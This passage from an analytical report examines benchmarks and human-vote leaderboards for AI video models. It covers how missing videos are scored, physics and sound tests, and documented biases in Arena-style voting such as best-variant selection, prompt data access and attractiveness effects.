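| Kling V3 Pro | 64.06 | – | – | Joint third |

PixVerse V6 and Vidu Q3 Pro shared fourth place. SuperCLUE lists foreign models for comparison only, so version 1.5 has a score but no official place. Two Chinese models and Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash scored higher than version 1.5. Other foreign models may have too, since 快科技 names only two of those listed.

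For the two models with published sub-scores, the total is the simple average of their basic and applied ability scores. MiniMax H3 scored higher overall than Wan 3.0 because it was 11 points ahead on applied ability, although Wan was slightly ahead on basic ability.

SuperCLUE treats models within one point of each other as tied. By that rule, version 1.5 tied with Wan 3.0, which was 0.84 points ahead, and beat Seedance 2.5 by 1.16 points. Two models can each tie with a third without tying with each other. Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash also tied with Wan 3.0, but it beat version 1.5 by 1.59 points.

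快科技 does not describe the prompts, the judges or the criteria behind the two sub-scores, and it gives no margins of error. Models more than one point apart may still be effectively tied. For example, if marks for individual videos had a standard deviation of 20 points and the test had 200 prompts, each model's average would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 5.67-point gap between MiniMax H3 and version 1.5 is more convincing than the small gaps around version 1.5.

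### When a model makes no video

Some prompts in the SuperCLUE test produced no video, and SuperCLUE scored each missing video as zero. According to 快科技, the models that ran into restrictions on showing real people, clip-length limits or content filters included Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and PixVerse V6. 快科技 does not name Version 1.5 among them, but it gives only examples, so xAI's model may have had some zeros too.

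A few scores of zero can change a model's rank. The number of videos Seedance 2.5 missed is unknown, but the table shows what its average on completed videos would have been at several miss rates.

| Share of prompts with no video | Seedance 2.5's average on the videos it made |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64.6 |
| 2% | 65.9 |
| 5% | 68.0 |
| 10% | 71.8 |

If version 1.5 completed every video, Seedance 2.5 could have finished behind it just by failing to complete 2% of its own. If Seedance 2.5 failed to complete 10%, the videos it did complete averaged more than MiniMax H3's total score. SuperCLUE's result is therefore weak evidence that version 1.5 makes better videos than Seedance 2.5.

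When a model refuses a prompt, voters have no video to judge, so the refusal does not count as a loss. It can still affect the model's rating by changing the mix of prompts it is judged on. A model that wins 70% of votes on portraits and 40% on landscapes would lead by 35 rating points on an even mix, but trail by 70 if it refused every portrait.

*VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing videos can matter. It tested nine AI agents that make videos by writing code, without a video-generation model. Each agent had an hour for each of 239 tasks, and 224 of the 2,151 attempts ended without a playable video.

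AI judges marked the finished videos, and people voted on pairs of playable videos. The study then ranked the agents again, counting every missing video as zero. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first and second throughout, but all the other agents changed rank.

| Agent's model | Videos made, out of 239 | Place by marks, finished videos only | Place by human votes | Place by marks, missing videos as zero |
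|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 232 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 184 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 236 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 213 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 179 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 213 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 193 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini 4 Argon made only 77% of its videos, and its average mark fell from 3.99 to 3.07 out of 5 when the missing ones were counted. It ranked fourth both in the human votes and on marks for finished videos alone. Most of the failures came from poor time management, such as starting the final render too late, so the study doesn't show how often image-to-video models refuse a prompt, though refusals would affect a ranking in the same way.

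Which count is more useful depends on the buyer. A studio that animates photographs of real actors gets nothing from a model that refuses them, so it makes sense to score refusals as zero. Someone who animates landscapes may never trigger the filter and would learn more from the scores for finished videos. Diao and colleagues publish both counts, while 快科技 gives only SuperCLUE's totals with the zeros included.

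### Physics tests

No research benchmark published since June is known to have tested version 1.5 by name. Four papers from June to August include a Grok model, but none names version 1.5 in its results. The most detailed of them almost certainly used version 1.0.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments, such as a ball rolling into a rubber duck. It cites xAI's January launch page, accessed on 29 April, a month before the 1.5 preview appeared.

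The test uses 66 experiments, each filmed from three angles, which makes 198 test videos. An image-to-video model gets a frame from the recording and a description of the setup, then generates the next five seconds. Software compares the result with the real footage on four measures:

- where things move
- where and when they move
- where and how much they move
- how closely the pixels match

The recordings come from an earlier benchmark, Physics-IQ, which filmed every experiment twice to measure how much two real takes differ. A model gets full marks if its video matches the real one as closely as the two real takes match each other. If the movement in the two real takes overlaps by 80%, for example, and a model's video overlaps with the real one by 40%, the model gets half marks on that measure. Each video's score is the average of the four measures, and the model's final score is the average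 across all 198 videos.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Score with the original prompts | "Where and when" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video (almost certainly 1.0) | 34.8 | 32.7 | 21.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 | 31.7 | 26.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | 32.2 | 34.8 | 20.5 |
| Cosmos3-N | 29.1 | 23.3 | 22.0 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 | 15.7 | 27.0 |
| P-Video | 25.3 | 23.8 | 16.4 |

xAI's model came first of six, but its lead depended on the prompts. Rädsch and colleagues had corrected unclear descriptions and rewritten the prompts to suit each model. With the original wording, Alibaba's Wan 2.2 was first and Grok second. xAI's model was also better at where movement happened, with 52.7 points, than at when. On the combined measure of place and time, it came fourth.

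Sora 2 had scored much higher in October 2025, when a single run with the original prompts gave it 40.6, more than any model in the table. By April 2026, its score with the same prompts had dropped to 15.7. A fixed test can reveal this kind of change because a model's score does not depend on which models it is compared with. Repeating such a test every month could help explain why Seedance 2.0 gained on version 1.5 on Arena.

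A generated video marked against a recording can follow the laws of physics and still lose marks because, for example, a ball bounces a little differently than the filmed one.

*RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, August 2026) tested eight image-to-video models on 100 scenes of objects falling, bouncing or colliding. It used computer simulations instead of recordings, so the exact position of every object was known. xAI's model appears in the main results only as "Grok Imagine", which could mean either version.

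One of the ten measures, for which lower scores are better, is the error in an object's 3D path divided by the distance between its start and end points in the simulation.

| Model | Path error | Similarity to the simulated frames (1 is identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | 1.98 | 0.722 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 2.02 | 0.735 |
| Grok Imagine | 2.30 | 0.901 |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.47 | 0.879 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 2.63 | 0.902 |
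| Wan 2.2 | 2.64 | 0.925 |
| Kling 3.0 | 2.76 | 0.912 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 2.84 | 0.909 |

Grok Imagine's path error of 2.30 was the third smallest but still poor, since its objects were off course on average by more than twice the distance they should have covered. Every model did worst on free fall, the simplest scene, because a mistake early in a fall makes every later position wrong.

The two columns give almost opposite rankings. Videos from both Seedance models followed the right paths most closely but looked least like the simulated frames. Wan 2.2's videos looked most like those frames but had the third-largest path error. Jain and Wu did not combine their ten measures into one score, and no model led on all ten. Grok Imagine was second on one measure of visual similarity and second to last on depth.

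### A test of sound

*Beyond Time Shifts* (2026) is the only one of the four papers to test how well sound matches the picture. It tested six models on 185 text prompts describing physical events, using an AI judge that processes both video and audio. The judge checks whether each sound fits its cause and is timed correctly. Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 performed best.

The paper labels xAI's entry "Grok-3", which is the name of a language model. The entry was probably version 1.0, because the 1.5 preview in xAI's developer interface could not generate video from text alone. The result therefore cannot confirm xAI's claim that version 1.5 has better sound. The best evidence for that claim is still that version 1.5 leads version 1.0 by more on Artificial Analysis' board with audio than on its board without audio.

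### How far marks agree with votes

AI judges can reproduce a human ranking of whole systems much better than they can predict a single vote between two videos, because their errors largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks. In VibeVideoBench, the average marks from three panels of AI judges put the nine agents in almost the same order as the human votes, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). On individual pairs, the judges agreed with people only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was 63% when the two videos' marks were less than 0.2 apart and 86% when they were at least 0.5 apart.

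Marks would probably sort the best image-to-video models less well than the 0.98 suggests. The nine agents were spread over 537 rating points in the human votes, so most were easy to tell apart. The only two that swapped places were 18 points apart. On Artificial Analysis' October board with audio, the top seven models were within 19 points of each other.

High marks did not guarantee an acceptable video either. When voters in the study declared both videos in a pair bad, the AI judges' average mark was the same as for other pairs.

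SuperCLUE's scores mostly fit the votes. MiniMax H3 was first in SuperCLUE's table and on Artificial Analysis' October board with audio. Four of the five rivals in the SuperCLUE table were either above version 1.5 in both rankings or below it in both, assuming Kling V3 Pro is the model Artificial Analysis lists as the 1080p version of Kling 3.0. The exception was Seedance 2.5, one of the models given zeros for missing videos.

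How closely automatic scores match human votes also depends on what the scores measure. *V2V-Bench* (2026) compared the two for video-to-video generation, in which a model edits an existing clip. Both favored a Grok model for keeping the structure and content of the original video. They differed more on general quality, where people often preferred Veo 3.1 for its looks and smooth motion, but Grok had better automatic scores on several of those measures. Physics scores may match votes even less closely, since the original Physics-IQ study found almost no relationship between how realistic a video looked and how accurate its physics was.

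## Studies of how voting leaderboards go wrong

In June, the 1.5 preview reportedly led Seedance 2.0 by six points on Arena. A model gains six points by winning about nine more votes in every 1,000, so a slight bias in the voting, or in which scores Arena published, could have decided first place. Researchers have found several such biases on text and image leaderboards. None of their studies tested version 1.5, and few looked at video.

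The most detailed work is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. It examines Chatbot Arena, the text leaderboard that became Arena. The paper combined records of two million contests with 15 months of published ratings, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the site themselves, because Arena's public data leaves out unreleased models.

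Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. Working at Cohere gave them a stake in the result, but also data that outsiders lack, including the prompts Arena users had sent to Cohere's models.

### Publishing the best of several variants

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on the text leaderboard. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified each model's maker by asking the model. Arena published a score only for the version a company released, so a company could test many variants and release the one with the highest score.

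Publishing only the best variant's score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests two identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,450, and chance makes each measured rating either 5 points too high or 5 points too low. In three of the four equally likely combinations, at least one copy scores 1,455. The better score therefore averages 1,452.5, which is 2.5 points above the true rating.

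With more variants, it is more likely that one will score very high by luck. The table is based on the same approximation as the preview's interval of about ±9 points, and on the assumption that all the variants are equally good.

| Variants tested | Inflation if the company chooses after 1,000 votes each | What remains once the chosen variant has 5,500 votes | Inflation if the company chooses after 5,500 votes each |
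|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 1 point | 3 points |
| 5 | 13 points | 2 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 3 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 4 points | 11 points |

The figures in the middle column are smaller because only the first 1,000 votes influenced the choice. The next 4,500 are as likely to lower the score by chance as to raise it, so including them reduces the error.

Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about the size of the effect. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena replied that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000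 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. The approximation behind the table gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's estimate is plausible. A gain of 11 points is almost twice the lead that decided first place in June.

Cohere also tried this on the real leaderboard, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company can still benefit from noise by publishing only the higher score.

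When variants differ in quality, as real ones usually do, some of the gain from picking the best is genuine. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a slightly larger gap than chance easily explains. Arena argued that helping a company find its best model is good. Users benefit if the company releases the winning variant, but its published score will still be somewhat too high.

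In its first response, Arena said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison found this disappointing and said it skips the main problem, which is that a company can use the private scores to decide which model to release.

A related problem arose in 2025, when voters judged a different version of Meta's Llama 4 from the one people could download, a mismatch that more votes could not correct. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena described the version Meta entered as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version separately.

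There is no known evidence that xAI tested several variants of version 1.5 or chose among them by score. Arena's announcement came before the API opened, which suggests that xAI had at least one version tested early, but one test creates no selection effect. In its reply, Arena said that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as "labs like xAI/OpenAI", which implies about three to five earlier tests by xAI. Those would have been on other boards, since Arena launched its video leaderboards only on 6 August 2025, according to its changelog.

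If xAI did test five variants, that probably inflated Grok's score by 2 to 5 points, and 5 points would be most of the June lead. ByteDance could have done the same with Seedance 2.0, but Seedance had been on the leaderboard since at least early April, so new votes had had more time to dilute any luck in its score.

### Access to users' prompts

A developer that runs its model through its own API can collect every prompt Arena sends to it, on top of the test data Arena shares. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the text leaderboard's data, while models with downloadable weights or fully open code had together received 38.6%. That is close to Arena's own figure of 40.9% for open models.

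The shares were uneven partly because Arena showed some models much more often than others. In a single day, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests. The highest daily figure was 22% for an xAI model and 3.3% for one from Reka, a smaller company.

To test how much the data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena contests. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

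| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The increase from 23.5% to 49.9% equals about 200 rating points. General knowledge did not improve, so the model had become better at the kind of request Arena's users make, or at the kind of answer the judge favored. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by an AI instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard. The objection is fair, but 3% of that gain would be enough to match the June lead.

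Users also repeat prompts, and 7.3% of the text prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. People who upload their own photographs probably repeat prompts less often, so old video prompts may be less useful for predicting new ones.

xAI had plenty of opportunity to learn from Arena's video users. If most of the votes on its earlier 720p model came from separate contests, xAI's API had received roughly 200,000 starting images and prompts by 8 April, well before version 1.5 appeared. Nothing shows that xAI trained on them. If it did, the result would be a model that suits Arena's users unusually well, and six points would be an easy gain. It would also fit the preview's better showing on Arena than with Artificial Analysis' set prompts, but so would the two sites' different treatment of sound.

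LMArena, as the company was then called, defended both practices. It argued that if early tests and data help developers fit their models to millions of people's preferences, that is "a positive thing". This is true for people whose requests resemble those on Arena, but others can't assume that the ranking applies to them.

### Models that leave the contests

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 text models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 80% of proprietary models, 88% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open ones.

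A retired model's old votes still affect the ratings of its former opponents. This does more harm when users start asking for different kinds of things, as they have on the text leaderboard. The share of prompts there in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

The researchers simulated the problem with four models and two kinds of task. Model B, for example, beat model D in 90% of contests on the first task but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 contests were mostly on the first task and the next 1,000 mostly on the second. Removing model D halfway through produced a completely different ranking from keeping all four models throughout, because D's losses to B stayed in the record but D missed the later contests, where it would have usually beaten B on the second task.

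A second simulation showed that rankings can be wrong when too few pairs of models are compared directly. It ran 2,000 contests among seven models, but only between certain pairs, and four of the seven ended up in the wrong order.

The preview and Seedance 2.0 were both recent and active in June, so they probably met many of the same opponents on similar prompts, and a large distortion between them is unlikely. A distortion of a few points is possible because Seedance's record went back to the spring and the preview's did not. The simulation can't provide a realistic estimate of its size because it used extreme differences between tasks.

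### What Arena has changed

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (27 May 2025) included the first changes after the study. If a company tested more than ten models at once, its score would be labelled "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 new votes. The "preliminary" label that replaced it is better because it applies after any anonymous test, and the table above shows that five variants are enough to inflate a rating noticeably. If a company picked the highest-rated of ten equally good variants after 1,000 votes each, the winner's rating would still be almost 6 points too high on average after 2,000 new votes.

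Singh and colleagues had made five main recommendations. The policy Arena had in force in October 2026 fully meets one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena still gives the results of private tests only to the company |
| Limit how many variants a company can test, for example to three at once | No fixed limit, only the capacity of Arena's system |
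| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Favor the pairings that would reduce uncertainty most | Public models usually have an equal chance, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list, which it began in June 2025 |

In May 2025 LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July, so that others could reproduce it. But by April 2026 Arena's policy was to share only "a fraction of the data", and this was the version that applied when the preview joined the board. Outsiders would need all the votes to check the six-point lead.

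### Attractive faces

Voters can also be biased when the company and the leaderboard have done nothing wrong. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett asked whether people mistake an attractive face for a better picture.

The study used answers from 47 of its 51 participants. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four from best to worst. Some participants ranked by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. They then rated the attractiveness of every face from 0 to 100. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs.

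For the main test, Mannering and colleagues compared only the two real photographs in each set, since neither could contain an AI model's mistakes. Participants tended to rank the photograph of the more attractive person higher, even when asked about image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

The researchers then used the participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard with two competitors, real photographs and AI images. They ran the simulation 10,000 times with the less attractive photographs and the more attractive AI faces, shuffling the votes each time. They then did the same with the more attractive photographs and the less attractive AI faces.

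| Faces compared | Average attractiveness, photographs and AI images | Rating of the photographs | Rating of the AI images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive photographs, more attractive AI images | 34.1 and 67.9 | 1,438 | 1,562 |
| More attractive photographs, less attractive AI images | 63.5 and 53.7 | 1,506 | 1,494 |

The AI images led by 124 points in the first case, which means winning about 67% of votes, and the photographs led by 12 points in the second. The more attractive faces won both times, whether or not they were real.

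The 10,000 runs make the result look more precise than it is, because they all reshuffle the votes of the same 47 people. The published error of ±0.6 points therefore accounts for the order of the votes but not the choice of participants. Participants also rated the faces after ranking them, and ranking a face first may have made it seem more attractive. The 124 points come from an unusually large difference in attractiveness, and two competing AI models would rarely differ that much.

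But a much smaller difference in attractiveness would be enough for a model to gain six rating points. A straight line through the two results gives about 3 rating points for each point of attractiveness on the 100-point scale. On that rough basis, the model's faces would have to be about 2 points more attractive if every contest showed a face, or about 10 points if one contest in five did.

The study tested still images that different sources had made from scratch. Applying its findings to the June ranking would mean assuming that people judge moving faces as they judge still ones, and that one video model reliably makes faces more attractive than another. The second assumption is doubtful for image-to-video, because both models start from the same picture. A model could still smooth the skin, soften an expression or gradually make the face more conventional during the clip. The bias should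 matter more in text-to-video, where each model generates its own faces.

### What video voters reward

Research on video votes is thinner, and most of it comes from developers who ran small comparisons while building a model.

*DenseDPO* (2025), a paper about training video models on human preferences, reports that people tended to prefer slow-motion videos without visible faults to livelier ones with some. The paper calls its analysis preliminary. If Arena's voters share this preference, a model can gain votes by generating less motion than the user asked for. The effect could easily be as large as nine votes in 1,000, but it is unclear whether it would have helped the preview or Seedance. xAI advertised version 1.5's motion as more stable, which doesn't necessarily mean there is less of it.

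Voters may also prefer a better-looking video even when it matches the prompt poorly. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) describes a blind comparison on 40 prompts in which people answered separately which video in each pair matched the text better and which looked more coherent and plausible. Alibaba's Wan2.1-14B clearly beat the smaller Motif model on both questions, although Motif had a high overall score on VBench, an automatic benchmark. Because the same model won on both, the result doesn't show how people vote when the better-looking video follows the prompt less closely.

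People agree more about whether a video does what the prompt asked than about which of two videos looks better. In *CodingVBench* (2026), three people judged videos from MiniMax H3 and from two language models that make videos by writing code. Their agreement on whether H3's videos met all the visible requirements was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For visual preference it was 0.54 to 0.59. Differences in taste don't favor any particular model if the mix of voters stays steady, but a change in the mix can change the ratings, and a change of nine votes in 1,000 is small.

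*Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of image and video generation, argues that evaluations in general often overstate progress because they reward appearance more than structure, consistency over time, and cause and effect. This criticism applies to every model on the leaderboards, so it would affect the order of the top two only if one relied more on appearance than the other.

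The text a video model receives can matter as much as the model. Many video systems first use a language model to expand the user's prompt. *MOVA* (2026), a paper on a model that makes video and sound together, reports that prompt rewriting played a critical role in an internal voting test that also covered resolution and other settings. In the paper's public comparison, which collected more than 5,000 votes, every model used its maker's own rewriting method. Artificial Analysis also turns prompt rewriting on when a model's maker recommends it. These rankings therefore compare models together with their prompt rewriters, and a better rewriter could plausibly add more than six points to a model's score. Developers who send their own prompts directly may get different results.

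The results for the two Veo models on Arena's December board suggested that sound can also affect votes. Both leaders in June had sound, so any advantage one gained from it must have come from its quality.

It is unclear whether experts would have chosen differently, because direct comparisons of votes by the public and by film professionals on the same videos are hard to find. Artificial Analysis screens its evaluators for reliability, but reliable evaluators aren't necessarily experts.

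### Recognizing a model by its style

A vote isn't blind if the voter can tell which model made the video. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) shows that software can identify the model behind an image with high accuracy by comparing the image's features with the average for each model. The study covered only images, but video models may also have recognizable styles, and a visible watermark or a familiar voice would make them easier to identify.

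If voters could recognize a model's videos, a company's fans or opponents could vote based on its name. With the preview's 5,500 votes, turning about 47 losses into wins would have added six points to its score. If the preview appeared in 4% of contests and would otherwise have lost half of them, fans would need to vote in about 2,350 contests to do this. At Arena's March limit of two contests a day per person, 100 people would need 12 days. If the preview appeared in 43% of contests, as xAI's earlier model did in February and early March, they would need little more than a day.

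Arena has some protection against this through its filter for leaked identities and, since September 2025, the removal of votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. There is no evidence that anyone organized votes for or against version 1.5. The calculation shows only that a small group could have changed the result if the filters missed its votes.

### Who pays for the leaderboards

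Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, according to a company profile by Contrary Research. It now sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, an analysis by the private-company research firm Sacra, describes the paid product as the same voting system that produces the public leaderboard. Arena had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and ranked more than 400 public ones.

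Arena says its mission is "truthful and scientific evaluation" and that any developer can submit as many variants as its system can handle. Sacra considers neutrality commercially necessary because a ranking that customers could buy would soon become worthless to them, which gives Arena a strong reason not to alter scores. But Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* adds that paid campaigns look like a conflict of interest to the public even if the scoring is sound.

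The other two sites have ties of their own. Artificial Analysis works with leading AI developers, although it says it takes no payment for listings or results, and Design Arena has received funding from Y Combinator. It is unknown whether xAI pays any of the three.

A payment could affect a rating without changing any votes. A customer that tests more variants has more chances of a lucky score, and one whose models appear more often sees more of what users ask for. By the estimates above, testing five variants instead of one could add 2 to 5 points. Nobody can say whether such payments would have favored ByteDance or xAI in June without knowing what each company bought, since both are potential customers.
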